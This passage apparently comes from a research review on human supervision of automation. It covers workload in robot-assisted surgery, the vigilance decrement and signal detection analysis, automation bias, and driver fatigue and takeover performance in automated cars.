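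The team interprets two differences in the brain recordings as further signs of a lower mental load. Theta waves, which tend to strengthen when people hold more in mind, were slightly weaker over the front of the head with the robot (0.50 against 0.54 microvolts squared per hertz). Alpha waves were slightly stronger towards the back (0.42 against 0.39).

Stronger alpha waves can have other explanations, though. Zhang and colleagues proposed them as the marker of passive fatigue in their driving study. In the suction project, Barragan and colleagues found stronger alpha waves over parts of the scalp when they made a training task harder. Passive fatigue is unlikely after two minutes of operating, so relief is a reasonable interpretation here. In a surgeon who had watched a robot for an hour, the same change could mean that the surgeon was comfortable or had stopped following the operation.

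The measurements suggest that a steady camera makes the operating surgeon's work physically easier. But they came from a single surgeon, so they don't establish how others would respond, and two-minute runs are too short to learn much from about the fatigue that builds up over a working day.

### A drill that stops itself

The clearest case of automation adding to workload comes from ear surgery. To treat an infection in the bone behind the ear, a surgeon mills away bone close to the facial nerve and a large vein called the sigmoid sinus. A system called "navigated control" tracks the drill with a camera, compares its position with a CT scan and stops it at the edge of the safe area. Like the MAKO system for knees, it leaves the tool in the surgeon's hand.

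In *Automation in Surgery*, Luz, Mueller and colleagues tested navigated control with 14 advanced medical students and new graduates who had never done the operation on a patient. After two practice sessions, each participant operated on an artificial skull once with navigated control and once without. A tone sounded every 90 seconds on average, and they had to press a pedal as fast as they could. Slower responses meant the drilling was taking up more of their attention.

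Nobody injured a critical structure with navigated control, whereas three of the 14 operations without it damaged the sigmoid sinus. Heart rates were also lower with it. But the operation took 100 minutes instead of 64, average workload rose from 9.3 to 13.5 on a scale of about 20 points, and participants took 1,151 milliseconds to respond to the tone instead of 1,039.

The team blamed how the system was built rather than the idea of a protective stop. The drill often stopped when it was nowhere near a critical structure, for example because something had blocked the tracking camera's view. Participants had to look up from the microscope and check a separate screen to tell a false stop from a real one. The team suggested that the system could sound a warning or slow the drill instead.

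The results support this explanation fairly well. Frustration rose from 6.4 to 15.0, and no other part of the workload rating changed reliably on its own. The gap in response times was also widest in the second half of the operation, when participants were working near the facial nerve and the drill stopped most often. The lower heart rates suggest that participants were less worried about injuring the patient even while the machine annoyed them, a difference that a single workload score would not have shown.

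False stops are a less convincing explanation for the effect on situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next). Partway through each operation, the team interrupted the participants to question them. On average, they answered 1.0 of three questions about the skull's anatomy correctly with navigated control, compared with 1.64 without it. The questions covered the position of the sigmoid sinus, which participants had injured when drilling without support. Someone who trusts the machine to stop before it injures the sinus has less reason to remember where the sinus is.

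The evidence for this is weak. Participants were about equally good at judging how close the drill was to critical structures, and their memory of completed steps and estimates of the time remaining did not differ reliably. The team thought that inexperience might also have played a part. It then trained 21 medical students over five sessions, about half of them with navigated control, before having them all operate without it. The two groups had similar situation awareness and workload, and neither injured a critical structure, so practising with the support had apparently not stopped students from learning the anatomy.

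A surgeon supervising a robot could face the same problem with false stops. If the robot halts whenever a camera loses sight of the needle, the surgeon has to find out why each time. That work would keep the surgeon busy, so the experiment is better evidence about the strain of dealing with an unreliable machine than about passive fatigue. As engineers remove the false stops, that strain should ease and the surgeon will have less to do.

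### Bedside teams with less to do

Robotic surgery has already taken work away from some people in the operating room. In a conventional keyhole operation, an assistant often holds the camera and pulls tissue aside. A surgeon at a robotic console can do much of this alone, while the assistant and the scrub nurse wait at the bedside to change instruments and deal with problems.

Wong and Crowe (2023), in *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, report that this lighter load can make the bedside team disengage, so that their attention wavers and they start side conversations. Teams that stay alert can solve problems and communicate faster. In some hospitals, learning to use the technology and teaching during the operation have helped keep the assistant and nurse involved.

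This is the closest thing in surgery to an observation of passive fatigue, because it concerns trained professionals during real operations. But it comes from a narrative review that summarises other people's research, and it gives no figures on how often attention lapses or whether patients are harmed. Wavering attention could also come from boredom, without lasting fatigue.

A supervising surgeon is responsible for the patient and has a much better view than a nurse whose line of sight the robot's arms may block, which could help the surgeon stay attentive. Wong and Crowe also note that looking into an enclosed console can shield the surgeon from distractions. But a lapse in the surgeon's attention could do more harm than an assistant's. A distracted assistant still works alongside a surgeon who is following every movement. If the surgeon's attention drifts during an autonomous phase, there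 may be nobody else following the stitches closely.

### Help with operating is different from watching

In almost all of these experiments, the person kept operating while a machine did something else. The suction arm cleared blood while students sewed, and the cameras followed instruments that surgeons moved by hand. The experiments therefore test relief from extra work, but not what happens when the robot does the main work and the surgeon only watches.

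In the suction study, automatic suction reduced the time that students' main instruments were idle, because students no longer had to put them on hold to clear blood. This kept the students busier with the operation itself. An autonomous phase would instead leave the surgeon's hands idle from beginning to end, so it could remove the benefit that made automatic suction useful.

Relief also depends on which task the machine takes over. In a simulation that Colan and colleagues describe, people and software shared a cutting task, and people found the cautery tool about twice as demanding to control as the gripper. Handing over the cautery would bring more relief but leave the person with the less absorbing job. Colan and colleagues also describe a robot that took over some of the needle handling when the surgeon's movements triggered it, which cut suturing time by 20%. The surgeon still took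 part in every stitch, so this is closer to using a power tool than to supervising an autonomous phase.

The standard workload questionnaire also cannot distinguish a surgeon who is sewing with less strain from one who has stopped paying attention, because both would give low scores. If Saxby and colleagues had asked their student drivers only about workload, the automated car would have looked like the best of the three conditions, even though engagement fell furthest there.

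No published experiment appears to have measured surgeons' fatigue or their ability to catch a fault while they watched a long autonomous phase. The review by Colan and colleagues excluded fully autonomous procedures, so it could not fill this gap. The experiments with autonomous suturing and gallbladder removal measured how well the robot performed, and most of their autonomous phases were too short to tire anyone. It is therefore unknown whether an hour of supervision would leave a surgeon less tired than an hour of suturing, or slower to react when something went wrong.

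Researchers could study monitoring fatigue without a robot that can sew for an hour. They could ask one group of surgeons to supervise a realistic simulation with a working stop control and a few bad stitches late in the task. A second group would sew by hand for the same length of time, and both groups would then have to deal with the same sudden bleeding. The researchers would have to measure engagement and missed faults as well as workload. The surgeons would know that no patient was at risk, so they might be less vigilant than in a real operation, but that would apply to both groups.

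## How missed faults increase with time on watch

During the Second World War, radar operators worked eight-hour shifts but began to miss many targets after a fairly short time at the screen, according to Noyes's history of vigilance research. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a monotonous test. Watchers monitored a pointer that moved round a blank white dial like a clock hand, one step per second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step.

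Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 skips in 20 minutes on the Mackworth clock, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than one movement in 100 was a skip. Performance fell sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events or respond to them more slowly as a watch goes on.

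In another version of the test, people watched the clock while also waiting for instructions by telephone. The extra task made them perform worse overall, but their performance rose sharply after the only message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. In a third version, Mackworth told people beforehand to expect more skips when a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone. The aircraft entered it after an hour, but this made no difference to their performance.

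Shalev concludes that people are incapable of sustaining performance over long periods. The telephone result suggests that this conclusion is too strong, because people who had been missing skips for half an hour could evidently still see them. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes also restored performance completely.

### Failing to see a fault and failing to call it

A surgeon may fail to report a needle entering too near the edge of a wound because the stitch looked normal, or because the surgeon noticed that it was slightly off and let it pass. A count of missed faults alone cannot separate these cases, so analyses based on signal detection theory also use how often a watcher reports a fault when there is none.

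The hit rate, H, is the share of real faults that the watcher reports. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of good stitches that the watcher reports as faulty. Researchers use these two rates to calculate sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Sensitivity measures how well the watcher can tell bad stitches from good ones. The criterion, c, measures how bad a stitch has to look before the watcher calls it a fault. At c = 0 the watcher has no bias toward either answer, and at higher values the watcher is more reluctant to call a fault.

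In an invented example, a surgeon at the start of a watch catches 95% of faults and needlessly stops the robot on 5% of good stitches. Later, the surgeon catches 80% of faults and stops the robot on 2% of good stitches. The robot places 40 stitches in each autonomous phase and one stitch in 200 is faulty, so 100 phases contain 4,000 stitches and 20 faults. This fault rate is close to the rate of skips in Mackworth's test, which is just over half a percent according to PsyToolkit, a website that hosts psychology experiments.

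| | Performance at the start of the watch | Performance later in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.29 | 2.90 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 0.61 |
| Faults missed in 100 phases | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Needless stops in 100 phases | 199 | 80 |

At the later rates, the surgeon misses four times as many faults, mainly because they have become less willing to call one. They are not much worse at telling a bad stitch from a good one. If only this ability (sensitivity) had changed, the hit rate would have fallen to 0.93 and the false alarm rate would have risen to 0.07. If only the willingness to call a fault (the criterion) had changed, the hit rate would have fallen to 0.85. The surgeon also makes fewer needless stops, so a colleague who noticed only those would think the surgeon had improved.

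The surgeon might also have missed faults through inattention. Suppose sensitivity and criterion stay the same as at the start, but the surgeon's attention is elsewhere for about 16% of the stitches. The hit rate again falls to 0.80, and the false alarm rate falls to 0.042. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.57 and a c of 0.44, which wrongly suggest that the surgeon has become less perceptive and more reluctant to report faults.

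Psychologists have argued for more than 50 years about which of these changes causes the vigilance decrement. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. He noted that when research also recorded false alarms, they tended to fall along with hits, so d′ stayed about constant while watchers became more cautious. But he thought signal detection theory was poorly suited to vigilance, partly because watchers raise so few false alarms that the calculated values can be badly wrong.

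The same problem would arise in surgery. In a phase with 40 good stitches, a single needless stop raises the false alarm rate from 0 to 0.025. With no needless stops, the surgeon's sensitivity cannot be calculated directly, because z(0) has no finite value. A hospital would have to pool many operations to estimate it.

Newer experiments mostly point to caution and lapses. Gyles and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found decisive evidence for both in experiments with 102 and 192 people, but no clear evidence for a loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reached a similar conclusion from existing data on 553 people. It responded to a 2021 experiment by McCarley and Yamani, which had found some loss of sensitivity as well. In 2026, a group that included Giesbrecht also found a change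 in criterion rather than sensitivity.

Fraulini and colleagues, who defend the older view that sensitivity falls, argue that the experiment by Thomson and colleagues was unsuited to separating the two explanations. The disagreement matters in practice because a surgeon who sees an odd needle angle and lets it pass might have stopped the robot if stopping were quick and easy. An easier stop control would not help a surgeon who was thinking about something else.

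### Watching automation instead of a clock

Molloy and Parasuraman studied a task closer to a supervisor's job in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). They used a flight simulator in which the automation failed only once. Some participants did a tracking task, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time. Others only monitored the engines, and a separate group did a simple visual vigilance task.

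In a 30-minute session, more people caught the failure in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10, both among those with three jobs and among those with the simple visual task. But people who only monitored the engines caught it equally well early and late. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people also detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task.

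A surgeon who only watches a robot is most like the people in the flight simulator who only monitored the engines, so half an hour of watching a complex display may be less of a problem than Mackworth's clock suggests, as long as the surgeon has no other duties. In practice, the surgeon may also be teaching a trainee or answering questions about the next patient. The flight simulator results also suggest that an extra task will not necessarily keep a supervisor alert.

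Drivers who only had to watch have done worse. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had people monitor the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Participants detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on. They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful, unlike the students in Saxby's automated car, who only had to wait for a clear signal. Greenlee's participants had to find the hazards themselves, as a surgeon watching for silent failures would.

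It is unclear why these drivers' performance declined when that of the people monitoring the engines did not. The drive lasted 10 minutes longer, which may have contributed, as may the need to search a changing scene, since gauges stay in one place. A row of stitches also stays in one place, which might help a surgeon, but a bad stitch can be much harder to recognise than an abnormal gauge reading.

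McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on partially automated driving, which the driver has to supervise. In one analysis they cite, the driver of a real vehicle had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. A driver could therefore watch for hours between interventions, but the drives in the reviewed papers lasted from two minutes to an hour. Only two of the papers reported drives on real roads.

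In nine of the 20 papers, each driver faced a single critical event, such as an obstacle that the car failed to detect. A single event is enough to compare groups of drivers, but it cannot show how one driver's detection changes over an hour. Repeating the event would show this, but drivers would be less surprised by it. A study of surgeons would face the same trade-off, because a surgeon who has just caught one planted fault will be looking for the next.

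Researchers also disagree about when the decline occurs. McWilliams and Ward place most of it in the first 15 minutes of a vigilance task. Teichner estimated that it ended at about 35 minutes, and pointed out that many experiments averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part. He also thought the loss of attention itself was small, and blamed eye fatigue for the larger declines when people had to follow moving signals. If he was right, surgeons might find it harder to keep following a moving needle than to keep checking finished stitches.

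The decline came later in a study of simulated drones. Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, had 131 students each supervise four drones for two hours. Software marked suspected enemy tanks in photographs, and the students authorised or rejected each strike. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% of the time for the other. The students also counted symbols on images and did several smaller jobs, at a rate of about two tasks a minute.

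With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task was fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the main dip in accuracy lasted from about 60 to 90 minutes. Students sustained their performance better on the easier symbol-counting task. Their engagement fell steeply over the two hours even though they had regular work to do, so occasional small tasks may not be enough to prevent passive fatigue.

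The students could see on a map when the drones were nearing the end of their routes, which may explain the late recovery. A surgeon can also see how much of a wound is still open. If the same thing happens in surgery, the surgeon would be most likely to miss a fault well into a long row of stitches but before the wound is nearly closed.

Wohleber and colleagues expected the students to rely more on the software as they tired. On the tank task, the students relied on it less, and by the end they were overruling it too often. One possible reason is that checking the software's advice had become an extra task, so tired students ignored the advice. But the students also had good reason to doubt the software, since even the better software was wrong about two times in 15. A surgeon may behave differently with a robot that almost never makes a mistake.

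### Rare faults and a trusted robot

If one stitch in 200 were faulty, about 82% of the phases in the invented example would contain no fault. Nearly every stitch that looked slightly odd to the surgeon would turn out to be harmless.

In signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on these odds and on how much worse a missed fault is than a needless stop. If the two were equally bad, the best criterion at the start of the watch would be about 1.6, and the surgeon would miss nearly half the faults. The neutral criterion of 0 is best only if a missed fault is 199 times as bad as a needless stop. Later in the watch, the surgeon acts as if a missed fault were only about 34 times as bad.

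Most surgeons would probably choose a ratio well above 34 if asked, since a faulty join in the bowel can leak and a needless stop takes a little time. But they do not work out a ratio while supervising a robot. Each false alarm interrupts the operation, and the run of good stitches makes the next fault seem less likely, so the criterion can drift without the surgeon deciding to take more risk.

Rarity only partly explains why people miss more faults over time. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and responded when one stayed on the screen slightly longer than the rest. The longer-lasting images made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream, far above the rate of bad stitches from any robot a hospital would use. People still detected fewer of these images as time went on.

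Trust can also make a surgeon complacent, which means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. A complacent surgeon may not look closely enough to notice an odd stitch, whereas a surgeon with a strict criterion looks at the stitch and accepts it.

Parasuraman and colleagues had participants monitor automation while doing other tasks. The automation's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures. A surgeon supervising a robot that sews equally well every day would also experience constant reliability.

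People differ in how readily they become complacent. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on pilots and automation, describes an experiment in which 40 students monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency, which asks about everyday machines such as cash dispensers, were worse at monitoring and tended to be more prone to boredom. In another experiment in the review, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

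More reliable robots can make operations safer even as the surgeons supervising them become less attentive. If the robot in the example became ten times as reliable, 100 phases would contain two faults instead of 20. A surgeon who missed both would still miss fewer than the tired surgeon, who missed four. Trusting a reliable robot is therefore not a mistake in itself, but the hospital would be wrong to treat the surgeon as a dependable backup and allow riskier autonomous phases on that basis.

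### Wrong guidance accepted without a long watch

Surgeons can also miss faults before they have had time to tire. In *The surgeon in the loop*, Morais and colleagues (2026) showed 19 surgeons still frames with overlays marking where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 incorrect overlays (61%). They did not have to follow a long operation, so a vigilance decrement does not explain these errors well.

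The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. People with this bias may overlook a problem that the system has not flagged. They may also act on wrong advice, as the surgeons in the overlay study did. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, likewise warns that surgeons may passively accept an incorrect recommendation.

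A surgeon supervising an autonomous phase can make both errors. When the robot moves its needle towards the tissue, the surgeon accepts the stitch by doing nothing, whereas accepting an overlay requires a decision about that particular picture. The 39% of wrong overlays that surgeons did not accept is far below the 95% hit rate at the start of the invented example. A wrong cutting line may be harder to judge than a bad stitch, but the figure is a reason not to assume that surgeons supervise well at first and only later get worse.

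Surgeons have good reason to follow guidance that is usually right. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose cutting lines with and without AI assistance, and experts rated them. The odds of an unsafe line with assistance were about a quarter of those without it. Telling surgeons to distrust such a system could do patients more harm than good.

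In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons looked for faults in videos of operations in which real injuries had occurred. Among surgeons with a Japanese certificate of skill in keyhole surgery, 84.6% recognised the injury in one video without AI overlays, and 70.4% did with them. That difference could easily be chance, and recognition was higher with the overlays among surgeons without the certificate. Even without overlays, about one in seven certified surgeons missed the injury, although they were looking for faults.

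### Experts and realistic tasks

Most participants in the vigilance experiments were students or other volunteers with nothing at stake. A surgeon is an expert watching a detailed picture of a patient, so one could reasonably expect a smaller decrement.

Teichner observed that complex situations tend to produce less of a decline than simple ones. The students with drones began their long decline in accuracy on the tank task only after 45 minutes, while standard vigilance tasks usually produce most of the decline within 30. Wohleber and colleagues also cite a drone experiment by Parsons and others in which the decline disappeared when people could destroy each threat they detected. Acting on the targets may have kept them involved. A supervising surgeon can also act on a fault, but would seldom have the chance with a good robot.

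*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies showing automation bias had used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. When specialists did tasks like those in their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

Expertise does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the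 figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

More experienced readers did much better, but even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong. Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough to establish trust, and a surgeon might see thousands of good stitches before the first bad one. The experiment may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

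Gawron describes an analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 in which pilots had lost track of what was happening. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because another task had distracted the pilot. Incident reports cover only flights on which something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often pilots monitor well. However, these incidents show that professional skill and personal danger do not always keep pilots watching, and that other duties in the operating room could matter as much as the length of the watch.

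Practice should help surgeons somewhat. Teichner cites two studies in which people missed considerably fewer signals as they gained experience. But he also suspected, from having sat through a number of these experiments himself, that motivation fell with every session. Surgeons would probably start out better at spotting a bad stitch than any student volunteer, but years of sewing by hand would give them little practice at looking for a fault that may not appear for weeks.

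## Takeovers after long automated drives

To take over, a supervisor has to notice a fault, understand it, get their hands on the controls and correct it in time. Most research on takeovers comes from driving simulators, and mainly covers Level 3 driving, where the car asks the driver to take control. These studies therefore mostly show how well a tired person can respond once alerted.

### How a takeover study works

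After some practice, a participant switches on the automation and lets the car drive. Eventually the car approaches something it cannot handle, such as a crashed vehicle or a stretch without lane markings, and issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on the display. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches that point.

The automated drive in a takeover experiment can be very short. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a simulator experiment at Delft, each person took over nine times, and the request came 30 to 60 seconds into each session. That leaves little time for passive fatigue to develop, compared with the 25 minutes to an hour that fatigue studies usually run.

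Time budgets of three to seven seconds are common, but *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, an experiment on people who had just been asleep, gave them 30 seconds. The simulated car raised the reclined seat, played a spoken request to take over, sounded a tone every five seconds and stopped when the time ran out.

Researchers measure how quickly drivers take over by recording when they first look at the road, when they have a hand on the wheel, and when they switch the automation off or start to steer or brake. Many count the takeover as starting when the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Measures of takeover quality include how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how steadily the car stays in its lane, how close it comes to hitting something, and whether it does.

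In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Part of this spread reflects how much time drivers had. In studies that compared large and small time budgets, drivers with the larger budget took 1.35 seconds longer. Presumably they could have acted sooner but used the extra time to check their mirrors or settle into the seat.

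Drivers who take over quickly may therefore still drive poorly at first. Zhang and colleagues point to studies in which drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) found that drivers needed eight to ten seconds after taking over to stabilise their steering and speed, and that their heart rate and skin conductance took longer to settle.

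### How soon drivers tire

In *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues tested 60 people aged 18 to 87 in a simulator in Braunschweig. Half drove late in the evening after a little under five hours of sleep, and the others drove during the day after nearly eight hours. In each half, 15 people drove by hand and 15 sat in a Level 3 car that kept its lane, overtook slower traffic and obeyed speed limits.

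*Tiredness and level 3*, a summary of the experiment published by the German insurers' accident research unit (UDV), shows how little the people in the automated cars had to do. The researchers told them they did not need to monitor the car, because it would always warn them when they had to take over. They had no phone and were not supposed to talk to the researchers. Every five minutes, trained assessors watched each driver's face on camera for a minute and rated tiredness from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired). A rating of 3 meant moderate tiredness, with signs such as closing the eyes for up to a second or staring without blinking.

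| Time until half the group looked moderately tired | Slept just under 5 hours | Slept nearly 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | about 20 minutes | about 35 minutes |
| Driving by hand | about 40 minutes | not within the hour |

Well-rested people in the automated car tired slightly sooner than people who were short of sleep but drove themselves. Several people in the automated car closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep. The drivers who were short of sleep also drove at night on a dark simulated road, so their results reflect both lost sleep and the time of day.

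The same thing happened on a real motorway. In *Highly automated driving*, Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues took 31 Audi employees along the A9 in a right-hand-drive car. Each participant sat in the left seat, with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, while a researcher drove from behind a curtain. The participants knew about the hidden driver, but rated the car 6.9 out of 10 on average for feeling automated.

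To make participants drowsy, the team played relaxing music, discouraged conversation and asked them to avoid caffeine for five hours beforehand. Of the 30 people it could rate, 77% became drowsy, with eye closures of one to two seconds, after an average of 30 minutes. One person became drowsy in the first five minutes. After an average of 42 minutes, 63% became extremely drowsy, with eye closures of at least four seconds or periods of dozing. Drives without the music and caffeine restriction would probably produce less drowsiness.

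In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) put people in a simulator for a 50-minute automated drive with nothing else to do. Participants reported more fatigue afterwards than after either a baseline period of manual driving or automated driving with a memory task. About 80% showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Their heart rates fell, they blinked more often, and beta waves, a fast brain rhythm, made up less of their EEG signal.

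In the doctoral thesis *Merging psychology and technology*, Coyne (2025) found that fatigue during prolonged automation came in peaks with brief recoveries between them. This could make takeover studies unreliable, because a driver who was struggling to stay awake a few minutes earlier may respond well if the request comes during a recovery.

Automation does not always make driving more tiring. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Fatigue Levels*, recorded more than 120 hours of heavy-truck driving on real roads. The truckers had higher heart rates, blinked less and kept their eyes open more with driver assistance than without it, which Huang and colleagues interpreted as less fatigue. Reaction times rose by 0.032 seconds for every two hours of unaided driving but did not change reliably during assisted driving.

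The important difference may be that a truck driver using assistance still has to supervise the road, whereas the people in the Braunschweig simulator could ignore it. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), Figalová, Bieg and colleagues used EEG in a real vehicle on a test track and found more fatigue and underload at Level 3. In *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, Pan, Logan and colleagues reviewed 29 studies and found that drowsiness tended to increase with both the level of automation and the length of the drive. The truckers were also professionals doing their normal work. Wariness of the system might partly explain their raised heart rates, but it would not easily explain their steady reaction times.

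### Tired drivers can respond quickly to a request

In the Braunschweig experiment, drivers had to take over when heavy rain began to interfere with the car's sensors. The car sounded a warning and showed a message, and five seconds later the vehicle in front braked from 120 to 80 kilometres per hour. People driving by hand heard a warning at the same point and faced the same braking vehicle. The rested drivers reached this point after about an hour, and the short sleepers reached it as soon as they looked moderately tired, but never before 15 minutes.

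| Step after the request | How the team recorded it | When 90% of people in automated cars had done it |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the road | Eye tracker | 1 second |
| Hand on the wheel, foot on or over a pedal | Video | 3–4 seconds |
| Switch the automation off | Brake pedal or control stalk | 6–7 seconds |
| First look at the side mirror and speedometer | Eye tracker | 12–15 seconds |

People in the automated cars regained physical control fairly quickly and handled the braking vehicle about as well as those who had been driving throughout. UDV was more concerned about the last step, in which drivers work out what is happening around them. It treats looks at the mirror and speedometer as signs of this, and these came up to six seconds later in the automated cars than in manual ones.

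The average gap was smaller. People in automated cars first looked at the speedometer after 12.2 seconds, compared with 10.4 seconds for manual drivers. Because the manual drivers also took more than ten seconds, despite having driven for the whole hour, a late look at the speedometer is weak evidence that a driver does not understand the situation.

UDV concluded that a Level 3 drive should last no more than 15 minutes if the driver has nothing else to do, because tiredness ratings rose significantly between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. The team did not compare takeovers before and after 15 minutes, so the experiment does not show that they become dangerous after that point. UDV also found that 12 to 15 seconds' warning was enough for most tired drivers.

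On the A9, drowsy participants were no slower to take over than alert ones. When raters judged that a participant had reached a certain level of drowsiness, the car sounded a takeover request, and brake lights appeared on two of three small dashboard screens that represented the lanes ahead. The participant had to steer the dummy wheel towards the free lane. Nine people did this when alert, when drowsy and when extremely drowsy. On average, they took 1.74 seconds to put their hands on the wheel when alert and 1.49 seconds in both drowsy states. The eight with complete steering data took an average of 2.09 seconds to steer when alert and 1.72 seconds when extremely drowsy.

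None of these differences was statistically significant, and practice could have hidden some slowing. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took over about one second faster the second time than the first. Weinbeer and colleagues checked for a practice effect with a second group that did no takeover while alert. When drowsy, this group responded about as fast as the first group had at the same level of drowsiness. But everyone had rehearsed the manoeuvre twice before the motorway drive, so neither group was new to it.

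Some of the drowsy participants made a startled sound when the takeover request came, and none of the alert ones did. A loud request can wake a dozing person and produce a fast reaction, but a startled driver might swerve without checking the next lane. Weinbeer and colleagues could not test this because the dummy controls did not steer the car.

In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, a takeover request shortened takeover times by 0.58 seconds on average, and takeovers were about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger reduction from takeover alerts, 64.7%. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but both analyses suggest that a driver's reaction after an alarm is a poor predictor of how the same driver would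 have reacted without one.

A takeover request does not always fully compensate for low alertness. Zhang and colleagues combined a few studies in which people whose eyes were closed beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than people who stayed alert with nothing else to do. This conflicts with the A9 result, where even people who had been dozing were no slower. The A9 participants only had to turn a wheel in a direction that the lights made obvious, and Weinbeer and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario was simple. Someone waking to a more complicated scene would need longer to decide what to do.

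### When longer drives lead to worse takeovers

Two experiments with similar tasks, one lasting 25 minutes and the other 50, produced different results. In the shorter one, *It's Out of Our Hands Now!* by Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, 56 BMW employees each took two automated drives. On one drive, they answered multiple-choice quiz questions on a tablet. On the other, the tablet showed P, q, p or d for 10 to 15 seconds at a time, and they had to touch the screen whenever a lower-case p appeared.

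The letter task made people sleepier, by their own ratings and by how long their eyelids stayed closed, while the quiz kept sleepiness about level. Yet takeover times did not differ reliably between the two tasks. When an accident blocked the lane, people took 2.65 seconds to take over after the letter task and 3.14 seconds after the quiz. When a sensor failed in a bend, they took 2.47 and 2.31 seconds. Braking, steering and lane-keeping did not differ reliably either, and one person crashed after each task. Jarosch and colleagues suspected that 25 minutes was too short to affect driving.

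Jarosch then ran a 50-minute version with Bellem and Bengler, in which 73 people did either the quiz or a monotonous monitoring task. This time the monitoring group took over worse. *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) summarises what seems to be the same experiment and reports that the quiz group started braking sooner for a crashed vehicle, although the two groups felt equally sleepy.

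The longer drive could plausibly explain the change, but the experiments also differed in design. In the 25-minute experiment, everyone did both tasks and took over twice, whereas the 50-minute experiment compared separate groups. Takeovers have also been no worse after other long drives. In *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), signs of fatigue appeared mostly after 20 to 40 minutes, but fatigued people took over no worse after an hour than alert people did.

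People in the 50-minute experiment were also monitoring something on a touchscreen rather than the road. A driver supervising a Level 2 car, or a surgeon supervising a robot, would already be looking at where a problem would start.

There is only limited direct evidence that fatigue affects the quality of a takeover more than its speed, though researchers often suspect it does. Weinbeer and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment, by Goncalves and others, in which drowsiness had clearly affected any measure of takeover. In that simulator experiment, drowsy drivers differed from alert ones in sideways acceleration, but they reacted as fast, braked no harder and came no closer to a collision. In the Braunschweig experiment, neither the speed of the response to the braking vehicle nor the driving afterwards was clearly worse.

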